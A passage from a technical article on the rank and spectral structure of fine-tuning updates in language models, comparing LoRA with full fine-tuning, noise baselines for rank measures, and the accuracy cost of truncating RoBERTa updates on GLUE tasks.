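and z lies slightly above the largest of them. How far above is a matter of choice. Varying it over a wide range changed θ* by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in a typical layer of the main language models they studied.

They tested the formula on 18 LoRA adapters by scaling each trained update up and down and noting where intruders first appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the layers. This figure alone is weak evidence, because assigning every layer the median threshold measured for its adapter does equally well. But that median is available only after the scans, and it is the same for every layer in an adapter. The formula needs only the base weights and the strength of the update's strongest component, and it separated layers with intruders from layers without them well (an AUC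 of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance). Intruders tended to appear somewhat earlier than predicted.

How often intruder dimensions appear depends heavily on the base model and the training settings. At rank 256, they appeared in 91% of Mistral-7B's adapted matrices and in none of OLMo-2-7B's. Halving the learning rate reduced the Mistral figure to 27%.

Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned two of their base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the examples they had used for LoRA. The updates spread their energy over about 385 and 345 directions, as measured by the participation ratio, another soft count. That is far more than in a rank-16 LoRA, but the energy is still spread unevenly, since most matrices in these models have several thousand directions. The strongest new component in these updates was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to create an intruder. Truncating such an update should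 not create intruders, because the components it keeps stay at their original strength. A truncated update and a LoRA of the same rank can therefore change the base model in different ways.

### Whether the rank itself is the limit

When LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning, the cause could be its low rank or simply its small number of trainable values. Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RandLoRA*, separated the two with an update of the form

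ΔW = B₁Λ₁AΓ₁ + B₂Λ₂AΓ₂ + … + BₙΛₙAΓₙ.

The thin matrices A and B₁, …, Bₙ are random and fixed. Training changes only the diagonal matrices Λ and Γ, which rescale the rows and columns of the thin matrices. Each term has low rank, but with enough terms the sum has full rank. A modest number of trained values therefore controls a full-rank change, as in the random-subspace experiments.

They tested this on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, using 22 image classification datasets and keeping the number of trainable values about the same. LoRA at rank 32 averaged 83.7%. RandLoRA averaged 83.6% when restricted to rank 32, 85.3% when restricted to rank 384, and 86.0% at its full rank of 768. Since RandLoRA did no better than LoRA at rank 32, the gain seems to come from the higher rank.

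In other tests, RandLoRA's advantage over LoRA was small or absent. On eight commonsense reasoning tests, Llama3-8B scored 85.6% with RandLoRA and 85.2% with LoRA after training on 170,000 examples. With 15,000 examples, LoRA scored higher, at 83.1% compared with 81.3% for RandLoRA. LoRA also came close to full fine-tuning on DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. Albert and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's features need little adjustment because they are almost ready for classification, whereas CLIP's need more. RandLoRA is also slower to train, taking 67% longer than rank-32 LoRA on Llama3-8B.

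They support their case with the Eckart–Young theorem, which implies that a rank-r LoRA can come no closer to the fully trained update than that update's own rank-r truncation does. But this limits only the distance to one particular solution, and a LoRA run can reach a different one. The CLIP result also doesn't show how much accuracy truncation would lose, because a rank-32 limit during training restricts every step, while truncation applies the limit once, after full fine-tuning has found a good solution.

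### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA's best learning rate was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same rate would be unfair to one of them. On datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, the loss at high ranks followed almost the same curve as in full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, the loss followed that curve at first and then fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner it slowed.

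Thinking Machines concluded that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when it adapts all the layers, especially the MLPs, and has enough trainable values to hold the information in the data. Hu and colleagues had adapted only attention matrices. In Thinking Machines' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, adapting attention matrices at rank 256 did worse than adapting MLP matrices at rank 128, though both used about 250 million trainable values.

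Large training batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines attribute this to the product BA, which is harder to optimise than a single matrix. If they are right, part of LoRA's shortfall comes from difficulty in optimisation rather than the lack of a good low-rank update.

In reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers, even a rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on mathematics. Thinking Machines had expected this from a rough estimate of how much information the training provides. The algorithm they used learns from a single reward per attempt, which carries about one bit. Some 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provide about 320,000 bits, fewer than the 3 million trainable values in a rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B. This estimate limits how much such training can teach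 a model, but not the rank of the update from full fine-tuning, because a few bits can specify a matrix of any rank, just as 207 numbers specified full-rank changes to RoBERTa-Large.

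## How concentrated updates are compared with random matrices

Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of an update, so its updates show how many directions training uses without a rank limit. This number depends heavily on the measure, and several common measures give almost the same value for a trained update as for a random matrix.

### How many components hold 90% of the energy

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, both with full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. One set of runs continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python files or mathematical web pages. The other made up to 16 passes through question-and-answer data, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They tuned the learning rate for each method and applied LoRA to all the attention and MLP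 matrices. They tested the code models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and the mathematics models on the GSM8K test set, which has 1,319 grade-school word problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, 20 billion tokens | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
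| Code questions, 4 passes | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| Mathematics questions, 4 passes | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |

LoRA fell furthest behind full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. The base model solved 14.5% of GSM8K. Training on mathematical web pages raised that score by 14.8 points with full fine-tuning and by 5.7 with rank-256 LoRA. With question-and-answer data, rank 256 closed most of the gap in mathematics and all of it in code, where full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7% after eight passes. These results fit Thinking Machines' later finding that LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning when it has enough trainable parameters for the data. LoRA also caused less forgetting. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 model averaged 61.7% on three tests of commonsense and science questions, compared with 54.5% for the fully fine-tuned model.

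To see whether the rank limit could explain the shortfall, Biderman and colleagues took the SVD of the full updates from the code pretraining runs. At eight points between 0.25 billion and 20 billion tokens, they counted the components needed to hold 90% of each update's energy. The count was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank at the first point, and it grew with further training. It was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last. For the query matrix in layer 26, it was roughly 2,000 out of 4,096. Storing only those components reduces the space needed for that matrix's update by about 2%.

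They saw nothing unusual in these spectra and noted that adding weak random noise to a matrix produces similar ones. Random-matrix theory supports them on this measure. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the strongest 51% of the components hold 90% of the energy. That is about 2,090 components for a matrix of this size, so a count of 2,000 is very little evidence of structure.

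Biderman and colleagues acknowledged that the task may need a lower rank than the update has. They analysed only continued pretraining, and thought updates from question-and-answer data might have a lower rank.

### Five measures and their values for noise

Altaf calculated five measures on the same updates and compared each one with its noise baseline, the value it takes on a random matrix of the same shape. Let pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) be the share of the energy in component i. The measures are:

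- **Threshold count:** the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest.
- **Energy rank:** the smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ is at least 0.9, the count Biderman and colleagues used.
- **Effective rank:** the entropy-based count that Shuttleworth and colleagues used, which works with unsquared singular values.
- **Participation ratio:** 1 / (p₁² + … + pᵣ²).
- **Stable rank:** 1 / p₁, the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest component.

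Doubling an update leaves all five measures unchanged. But Gurung and Campbell (2025), in *HYPERADAPT*, count the singular values above a fixed threshold of 0.01, so scaling up an update can raise its count without changing the relative sizes of its singular values.

Three of the measures are closely related through the Rényi family of effective ranks,

R(α) = (p₁^α + … + pᵣ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0, R(α) counts every nonzero component as one, while the threshold count includes only components above a cutoff. At α = 2 the formula gives the participation ratio, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the stable rank. A higher α gives the strong components more influence. The energy rank and the effective rank are not in this family, but for the updates Altaf measured they fall between the threshold count and the participation ratio. Each measure's distance from its own noise baseline is informative,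 but a stable rank below the participation ratio is not, because R(α) never increases with α for any matrix.

For stable rank, the baseline has a simple formula. Take an m by n matrix of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. Its energy is about mn. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the spectra of large random matrices, puts its largest singular value close to √m + √n. Dividing the energy by the square of that value gives

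stable rank of noise ≈ mn / (√m + √n)².

This is a quarter of the full rank for a square matrix, and 49% (439 of 896) for the 896 by 4,864 MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Altaf checked the formula against pairs of randomly initialised models, and it was accurate to within one percentage point for every matrix shape.

The earlier example, a 4,096 by 4,096 update with 32 components of strength 1 and 4,064 of strength 0.1, shows how much the measures can differ. All values are percentages of the full rank.

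| Measure | Example update | Large square random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 100 | 99 |
| Effective rank | 90 | 80 |
| Energy rank | 82 | 51 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 50 |
| Stable rank | 1.8 | 25 |

The update is less concentrated than a random matrix by the first three measures, because its many weak components all have the same strength. It is more than ten times as concentrated by the last two. Its 32 strong components hold 44% of the energy, far more than they would in any random matrix of this size.

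Stable rank can also mislead, because one dominant singular value can hold it near 1 while many other directions remain active. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), which compresses whole weight matrices instead of updates, uses effective rank for this reason. In its experiments, effective rank was a better guide than stable rank to how far a matrix could be compressed.

### A few strong components and a long tail

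Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instructions with model answers, for three epochs of about 1.75 million tokens each. The difference between two random initialisations of the same model served as the noise. The table gives averages over the attention and MLP matrices, as percentages of the full rank.

| Measure | Update | Noise | Gap to noise | Base weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3 | 99.6 | 2% | 97.6 |
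| Effective rank | 81.6 | 92.8 | 12% | 84.6 |
| Energy rank | 54.1 | 71.6 | 24% | 59.0 |
| Participation ratio | 38.1 | 75.4 | 49% | 53.7 |
| Stable rank | 9.7 | 43.6 | 78% | 17.8 |

Altaf started with the threshold count and at first took 97% of full rank to mean that the update was diffuse. Mukherjee and colleagues report similar figures, 99.2–99.8% of full rank, for updates from reinforcement learning and preference tuning. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) reports that every MLP update in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B has full rank, although some of Mistral's query updates fall well short of it. These figures are hard to interpret without the noise value for comparison. The 1% cutoff is also arbitrary, and raising it to 10% puts the Qwen update 18% below noise instead of 2%.

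The same update is 4.5 times as concentrated as a random matrix when measured by stable rank. Its strongest component holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% in a random matrix. Without that component, the update's stable rank is still only 12.6% of the maximum, compared with 44.0% for a random matrix. Ryu and colleagues had already plotted the spectra of RoBERTa updates against the Marchenko–Pastur law and found them more concentrated than the law predicts.

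However, the strongest component holds only 4.2% of the energy, and holding 90% takes more than half of all the components. Storing that many components takes more space than storing the full update for a square matrix, and about 64% as much for an 896 by 4,864 matrix. The update therefore has a few components that stand far above noise and many weak ones that together hold most of the energy. Biderman and colleagues were right that such updates have high rank, and Altaf's figures also show that their strongest components are far from random.

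Concentration varies by matrix type. The query updates had a stable rank of 3.2% of the maximum, compared with 25% for noise, and the value updates had one of 25%, compared with 54% for noise. The update to the MLP's down projection was about as concentrated as the base weights, but averaged over all types, the updates were more concentrated than the base weights. Keeping the same fraction of components in every matrix would therefore probably keep quite different shares of the energy.

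### Released models and the rounding floor

Companies' fine-tuning is longer and more varied than these runs. Altaf measured thirteen public pairs of models and compared each update with one random matrix of the same shape. The size column compares the update's Frobenius norm with that of the starting weights.

| Update | Size relative to weights | Stable rank, % of maximum | Noise, % of maximum | Components above rounding floor |
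|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, instruct | 8.1% | 8.6 | 35.4 | 96% |
| SmolLM2-360M, instruct | 7.6% | 3.9 | 35.6 | 95% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, instruct | 6.2% | 7.5 | 33.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruct | 7.8% | 28.0 | 43.4 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 1.2% | 5.1 | 43.2 | 78% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruct | 12.7% | 12.4 | 34.2 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruct | 8.4% | 8.2 | 37.3 | 97% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to instruction tuning | 9.8% | 8.0 | 33.6 | not computed |
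| OLMo 2 1B, instruction to preference tuning | 0.4% | 1.2 | 33.6 | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference tuning to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 1.3 | 33.6 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 19.4 | 43.4 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 19.1 | 43.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 20.0 | 43.2 | 100% |

All thirteen updates are more concentrated than random matrices, by a factor of 1.6 to 27, but their threshold counts are still 91–99% of full rank.

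The last column deals with rounding error. Public models are usually stored in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant bits of each weight, so subtracting two of them adds a small matrix of rounding errors to the update. Altaf simulated that matrix for each pair and used its largest singular value as a floor, since rounding alone cannot produce a stronger component. In most pairs, more than 90% of the components lie above the floor. In the last two OLMo 2 stages hardly any do, and 39% and 52% of the entries in those updates are exactly zero because both models store the same number. The very low stable ranks of these two updates reflect a few real components on top of rounding error, and Altaf draws no conclusion from them about preference tuning.

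A matrix can have a lower stable rank than a random matrix without being a meaningful update. The difference between the fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B release and the unrelated main version of its base model had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for the genuine update. Any two trained networks apparently differ in a concentrated way.

In Altaf's own training runs, the updates were more concentrated than the base weights, but this did not always hold in larger models. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) reports average stable ranks for eleven updates from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. In five of the eleven, the update had a higher stable rank than the base weights. The paper gives no noise baseline, but one can be calculated from the formula for the OLMo 3 attention matrices. A random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a stable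 rank of 1,024, while the OLMo 3 update averages 200 over all its matrices, so it is still much more concentrated than noise.

Those five were also the largest updates among the models with at least 7 billion weights. Each was more than 7% of the size of the weights, with a stable rank between 156 and 382. The other five updates to models of that size were smaller than 4% of the weights and had stable ranks of 11 to 64. Biderman and colleagues also saw the number of components grow with more training. The recipes differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but heavier fine-tuning seems to spread an update over more directions. Extrapolating from small models is therefore risky, because the amount of change also depends on model size. According to *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026), instruction tuning changed Qwen models with fewer than a billion weights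 three to four times as much, relative to their weights, as those with 3 billion or more.

### How much the training data matters

Updates seem to be concentrated in a few strong components whether or not the model is learning to follow instructions. Altaf trained the same model on Wikipedia articles and on Python files, with the same settings and number of tokens. The stable ranks were 9.3% of the maximum for Wikipedia and 9.4% for code, compared with 9.7% for instructions. On the second, smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, they were 2.0% for Wikipedia, 3.4% for code and 2.5% for instructions. Repeating the runs with new seeds and new samples of data changed these values by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the data clearly has some influence on the smaller model, but instructions fall between the other two.

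The code and instruction runs used the same number of tokens, but Python files are long, so the code run had only about 680 optimiser steps while the instruction run had 1,840. Matching the steps instead required 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens of code, and raised the code run's stable rank to 11.4% on Qwen and 4.2% on SmolLM2. More training on the same kind of data again produced a less concentrated update.

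Altaf shuffled the words within each Wikipedia document, which leaves little to learn beyond how often each word occurs. Fine-tuning on this text produced the most concentrated updates of all, with stable ranks of 4.2% on Qwen and 0.9% on SmolLM2, and a single component held 9% and 21% of the energy respectively. It is unclear why these updates were more concentrated than the others. A push towards common words doesn't account for the difference, because the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates also lined up with word frequency in the late layers. Since shuffled text can produce such concentrated updates, a steep spectrum can't be taken as a sign that the model has learned something useful.

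Altaf ran a similar control for preference tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. One model was trained on 10,000 pairs, and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half, so that there was no overall preference to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about chance. Their updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank, 5.3% and 5.5%.

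The training data affects an update's directions more than its spectrum. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates, using the overlap measure from the LoRA experiments of Hu and colleagues. On SmolLM2, the overlap was 0.34 to 0.51 between two runs on the same kind of data and 0.12 or 0.13 between runs on different data, while random directions would give 0.02. The difference was smaller on Qwen, with overlaps of 0.26 to 0.32 for the same kind of data and 0.20 to 0.22 for different data. This measure ignores the sign of a direction, so it could not distinguish real from swapped preferences, but the cosine similarity between whole updates could. That similarity was 0.084 between two DPO runs with correct labels and 0.001 between the second of these and the swapped run. Even the higher figure is low, so most of an update differs from one run to the next.

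### Random updates of the same size

A steep spectrum does not indicate what an update does, and neither does the spectrum of the fine-tuned weights. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculated the effective rank of whole weight matrices in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models before and after fine-tuning, and found the two values nearly identical. One key matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 both times. They took this as evidence that fine-tuning is superficial, meaning that it only brings out abilities the base model already has.

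Altaf reproduced the measurement on two of their models and then repeated it with random updates. The test added a random matrix to each attention and MLP matrix of the Qwen3-0.6B base model, with the same Frobenius norm as the real update to that matrix. The effective rank of the weights changed by 0.5%, compared with 0.13% for the real update. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to 4.1% in one draw and 4.8% in another. Adding the real update instead gives the instruct model, which scores 64.5% with its own prompt format. Effective rank barely changes in either case, so it cannot be used to tell whether an update is superficial, deep or destructive.

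In a further version, Altaf kept the real update's singular values and randomised only the directions, and accuracy was 5.8%. One can therefore tell very little about an update's effect from its singular values without also knowing the directions of its components. Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that ran past the length limit, but only 7–8% of the answers that finished were right, compared with 63% for the base model.

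Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning barely changed the singular values of the weights. They then removed the part of each update that only strengthens or weakens the base matrix's existing components, and kept the part that connects input and output directions in new ways. Training had improved the average score on five mathematics tests by at least a point in 25 cases. In 24 of them, the model with the reduced update scored within 4.3 points of the model with the full update. The exception, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and often got stuck repeatedly questioning its own reasoning. Most of the improvement thus came from changes that barely affect the weights' singular values.

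### Removing the tail, and the dispute over Timber

Wu and colleagues also proposed Timber, a method for improving fine-tuned models by editing the update. It computes the effective rank of each update matrix, keeps that many of the strongest components unchanged, and multiplies the rest by a factor λ below 1. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary truncation. They chose λ for each of seven models from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and reported that the average score on five benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Qwen3-0.6B gained most on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where its accuracy rose from 23.7% to 28.8%.

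Altaf doubts that the edit does anything. Effective rank is close to its maximum even for noise, so the cutoff lies far down the spectrum. For Qwen3-0.6B, the cutoff keeps 83% of the components and 98.9% of the energy. The reported gain for this model came at λ = 0.8, where the edit changes the update by a matrix with only about 0.04% of the update's energy. Such a small edit could still matter if the model were unusually sensitive to those directions, so Altaf tested the edit on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond.

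On GSM8K, Timber with the recommended λ = 0.2 left accuracy at 62.3%. The chance of finding a correct answer in eight attempts rose by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. On GPQA-Diamond, all three values of λ raised accuracy by less than a point, with margins of about three points either way. These margins rule out a gain as large as the one Wu and colleagues reported for this model, but not a gain of one to three points. Altaf used a different prompt from Wu and colleagues, four attempts per question instead of three full repeats, and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer instead of 8,192. Doubling Altaf's limit made no difference. Altaf did not test the model's thinking mode, where Wu and colleagues also found gains.

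Shrinking the entire update did more than editing the tail. Multiplying it by about 0.75 raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 points. On GPQA-Diamond, Altaf shrank it to about two thirds of its size and accuracy fell by 3.1 points, though the margin of error just included zero. Wu and colleagues had found uniform scaling fragile. On Llama-3.2-1B, a factor of 0.95 helped slightly, but smaller factors quickly made the model worse. These mixed results give little support for a general claim about either method.

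In the runs most informative about truncation, Altaf removed the tail completely and tested on the first 300 GSM8K problems. The fine-tuned model solved 63.4% of them.

| Cutoff | Energy removed | Accuracy | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 1.1% | 63.9% | +0.5 (−1.3 to +2.3) |
| Stable rank | 59% | 59.3% | −4.2 (−6.9 to −1.4) |

The second cutoff kept only about 12% of the components, and the model still answered most of the questions it had answered before. But it lost 4.2 points of accuracy, which could be most of what fine-tuning had added on this test. The base model, given eight worked examples, already solves 59.5% of the full test, about five points less than the fine-tuned model, though the prompts and sampling differ too much to calculate the share of the gain retained. Part of the loss came from answers that never reached a conclusion, as the share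 of finished answers fell from 96.5% to 90.6%.

These runs also suggest that the tail is not merely noise. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a method for restoring abilities lost in fine-tuning, assumes that each update consists of a low-rank signal and a remainder that behaves like a matrix of independent random numbers. A tail with 59% of the energy has 77% of the update's Frobenius norm. Random updates only somewhat larger than that destroyed the model, yet the real tail does no visible harm when left in place, and removing it lowers accuracy. The tail's directions are therefore probably unlike those of noise, though its singular values may be similar. Altaf did not test this directly by trying a random matrix with the same norm as the tail.

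All of these edits involve one model with 0.6 billion weights, and the random updates were tested on a single benchmark. Altaf worked alone with one 6-gigabyte graphics card, so the training runs were limited to models of 0.36 and 0.5 billion weights, and most were done only once. The nearest comparison for a larger model is by Wu and colleagues, who truncated the update of Qwen3-8B at eight points. Keeping 95% of the energy gave an average of 74.08 over five benchmarks, compared with 74.09 without truncation. The other settings scored between 73.8 and 74.6, with no clear trend. None of the settings would save much space. The lowest fraction of components they set directly was 80%, which retained 97.4% of the energy. For any square matrix, storing that many components takes more space than storing the full update.

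## RoBERTa on eight language tasks: accuracy at each rank

Ryu and colleagues appear to have been the first to measure systematically how much truncation reduces accuracy. Their main model, RoBERTa-Large, dates from 2019, and much larger models can now classify text from a prompt alone. The study is still useful because it tests one model at six ranks on eight tasks.

The tasks come from GLUE, a benchmark of English-language understanding. MRPC and QQP test whether two sentences are paraphrases, MNLI and RTE test whether one sentence follows from another, and QNLI tests whether a sentence answers a question. SST-2 tests whether a film review is positive, CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical, and STS-B how similar two sentences are. Ryu and colleagues fully fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa-Large on each task with the official training settings, truncated every matrix's update to the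 same rank, and tested the result. Scores are the percentage of correct answers, except on CoLA and STS-B, where they are correlations times 100.

| Rank | Megabytes | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | STS-B | MRPC | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 63.4 | 91.6 | 90.4 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| 16 | 36 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 65.4 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
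| 32 | 70 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 66.1 | 91.9 | 91.4 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| 64 | 136 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 94.7 | 96.0 | 65.8 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| 128 | 270 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 67.5 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| 256 | 538 | 90.1 | 92.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 67.7 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| Full update | 1,360 | 90.1 | 92.2 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 67.8 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 88.8 | 89.4 |

Each matrix has 1,024 components, so truncating to rank 8 keeps fewer than 1% of them. This takes 1.5% of the storage the full matrices need and lowers accuracy by 3.2 points on average. Rank 128 lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points but takes a fifth of the storage.

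MNLI and QQP account for half of the total loss at rank 8. They lose 6.4 and 6.2 points, while SST-2 loses 0.9 and STS-B 0.4. QQP also recovers most slowly and is still 0.9 points short at rank 128. Small differences on RTE mean little because its validation set has only 277 examples, so the gap between 88.1 and 88.8 comes from two answers.

RoBERTa has no base score on these tasks, and training only a new classifier on the frozen model doesn't give a usable one. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, tried this on MRPC with BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, and in all ten runs the model labelled every pair a paraphrase. Random guessing can serve as a rough baseline instead. MNLI has three labels, so guessing scores about 33%, and the rank-8 model keeps 89% of fine-tuning's gain over that. On SST-2, which has two labels, it keeps 98%.

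### Ranks 1 to 4

Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Optimal Singular Damage*, truncated RoBERTa-Large updates much further, on five GLUE tasks and three other datasets. The table gives results for six of the eight. The AG News task is to sort news articles by topic, and IMDB is another set of film reviews.

| Rank | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8 | 71.2 | 54.4 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 91.6 |
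| 2 | 56.5 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 70.8 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 75.8 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 72.4 | 92.0 |
| 4 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 92.1 |
| Full update | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 92.3 |

With one component per matrix, RoBERTa classifies film reviews almost as accurately as it does with the full update, but it does no better than guessing on MNLI. Adding a component can lower accuracy, as it did on AG News from rank 1 to rank 2, even though it always reduces the error in the weights.

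On MNLI, their rank-4 model scored 3.2 points higher than Ryu and colleagues' rank-8 model, although the two fully fine-tuned models were almost equally accurate. Accuracy at a given rank therefore depends on the training run as well as the model and task.

Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri also got higher accuracy from the same storage by keeping more components and setting the least important entries of the singular vectors to zero. They judged importance partly from gradients on a small validation set. This raised the average over all eight datasets from 72.0 to 79.5 when storage matched a rank-1 truncation, but by only half a point when it matched rank 4.

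### Longer training and larger updates

Ryu and colleagues suggest that MNLI and QQP lose the most accuracy because their updates are larger. Fine-tuning on these two tasks took about 37 times as long as on the others. They don't report the updates' sizes, but earlier and later work supports the link.

Radiya-Dixit and Wang found that BERT's distance from its base weights grew roughly with the square root of the number of training steps. Training on MNLI, for 36,816 steps, moved the weights furthest, and training on RTE, for 234, moved them least. Each data point is a different task, so differences in the data could also have contributed. *D-QRELO* reports a more controlled test, in which Llama 3.1 8B trained on between 100,000 and 14 million examples from a single mathematics dataset. The average size of an update entry rose from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and existing compression methods lost more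 accuracy as it grew.

Doubling every entry of an update doesn't change the share of its energy that truncation keeps, but it doubles the absolute error, which is what disturbs the model's outputs. The spectrum probably changed too. In the Llama runs, the average singular value grew sevenfold while the average entry grew just over fourfold, which suggests that the larger updates were also spread over more directions.

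Training length can't explain all the differences between the GLUE tasks. The official settings use about 124,000 steps for MNLI, 113,000 for QQP, 33,000 for QNLI, 21,000 for SST-2, and between 2,000 and 5,300 for each of the other four. CoLA and RTE are among those four, yet they lost 4.4 and 4.0 points at rank 8, far more than QNLI and SST-2. Ryu and colleagues mention the newly added classifier as another possible cause, but all eight tasks have one.

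MNLI does not need a high rank either. Ryu and colleagues trained a rank-8 LoRA on each task, and it scored 90.3 on MNLI and 90.9 on QQP, compared with 83.7 and 86.0 for the rank-8 truncations. LoRA averaged 89.1 with 3 megabytes of storage, or 88.4 when it was given no more training time than full fine-tuning. Good rank-8 updates therefore exist for these tasks, but keeping the eight strongest components of the fully trained update does not produce them.

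### Dividing a rank budget among the layers

Giving every matrix the same rank ignores differences between their spectra. In RoBERTa's last attention layer, the effective ranks of the four updates differed and changed unpredictably during training and from task to task. Ryu and colleagues therefore divide a fixed amount of storage among the matrices, a method they call Efficient Residual Encoding.

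Let Eᵢ(rᵢ) be the energy in the tail when matrix i, with mᵢ rows and nᵢ columns, keeps rᵢ components. The aim is to minimise

E₁(r₁) + E₂(r₂) + …, subject to r₁(m₁ + n₁) + r₂(m₂ + n₂) + … ≤ M,

where M is the total count of numbers to store. This is a knapsack problem, in which one packs items of different values and weights into a bag of limited capacity. Here the items are components, each with value σ² and weight m + n. Knapsack problems are hard to solve exactly in general, so Ryu and colleagues simplify this one. They allow fractional ranks and fit a smooth curve, exp(aᵢr + bᵢ) with aᵢ negative, to each matrix's tail energy. At the best division, the last bit of storage must remove the same amount of error in every matrix, since otherwise moving storage from one to another would reduce the total. In symbols,

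−aᵢ exp(aᵢrᵢ + bᵢ) / (mᵢ + nᵢ) = λ,

with the same λ for all matrices. Any choice of λ fixes all the ranks, which the method then confines to the range from zero to full rank. A binary search finds the λ that uses up the budget.

One can avoid the curve fitting by sorting the components of all matrices together by σ²/(m + n) and keeping them from the top until the storage runs out. Components of the same matrix take equal storage, so those with larger σ come first and the result is a truncation of each matrix. The energy kept falls short of the optimum by less than one component's energy.

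Neither procedure accounts for the way errors carry over from layer to layer, and strict minimisation can leave some matrices with rank zero. *D-QRELO* reports tests that compressed a quarter of the layers at a time, using a combination of rounding and truncation. In most models the first quarter was the most sensitive. To avoid extreme allocations, Ryu and colleagues blend their solution with a uniform rank r̄ that uses the same budget:

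rᵢ′ = (1 − α)rᵢ + αr̄, with α = 0.5.

They tested values of α from 0 to 1 on four GLUE tasks, with r̄ = 128, and compared the model's final outputs before and after truncation. The outputs matched best at intermediate values of α, and a suitable blend consistently gave a closer match than the uniform rank. They did not report accuracy for this comparison, so the blend's effect on accuracy is unknown.

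Fine-tuning can leave some matrices unchanged without a clear loss of accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and Wang froze BERT's key projections, deepest layers and word embeddings during fine-tuning, and the F1 score on MRPC was 88.7 instead of 89.4, a difference within the variation between runs. But in that experiment the other weights were trained with the frozen ones already fixed, whereas truncating an update to rank zero removes a change that the rest of the network had adapted to.

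### Rounding the singular vectors

The full version of Efficient Residual Encoding also rounds the entries of the singular vectors to 4 bits each and keeps the singular values at 16 bits. After rounding, the vectors are no longer exactly perpendicular or of length 1, so when the method rebuilds the update, it replaces them with the closest set of vectors that are. This replacement made the model's outputs more similar to those of the fine-tuned model.

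| Rank | Truncation alone: megabytes | Average score | With 4-bit vectors and divided ranks: megabytes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
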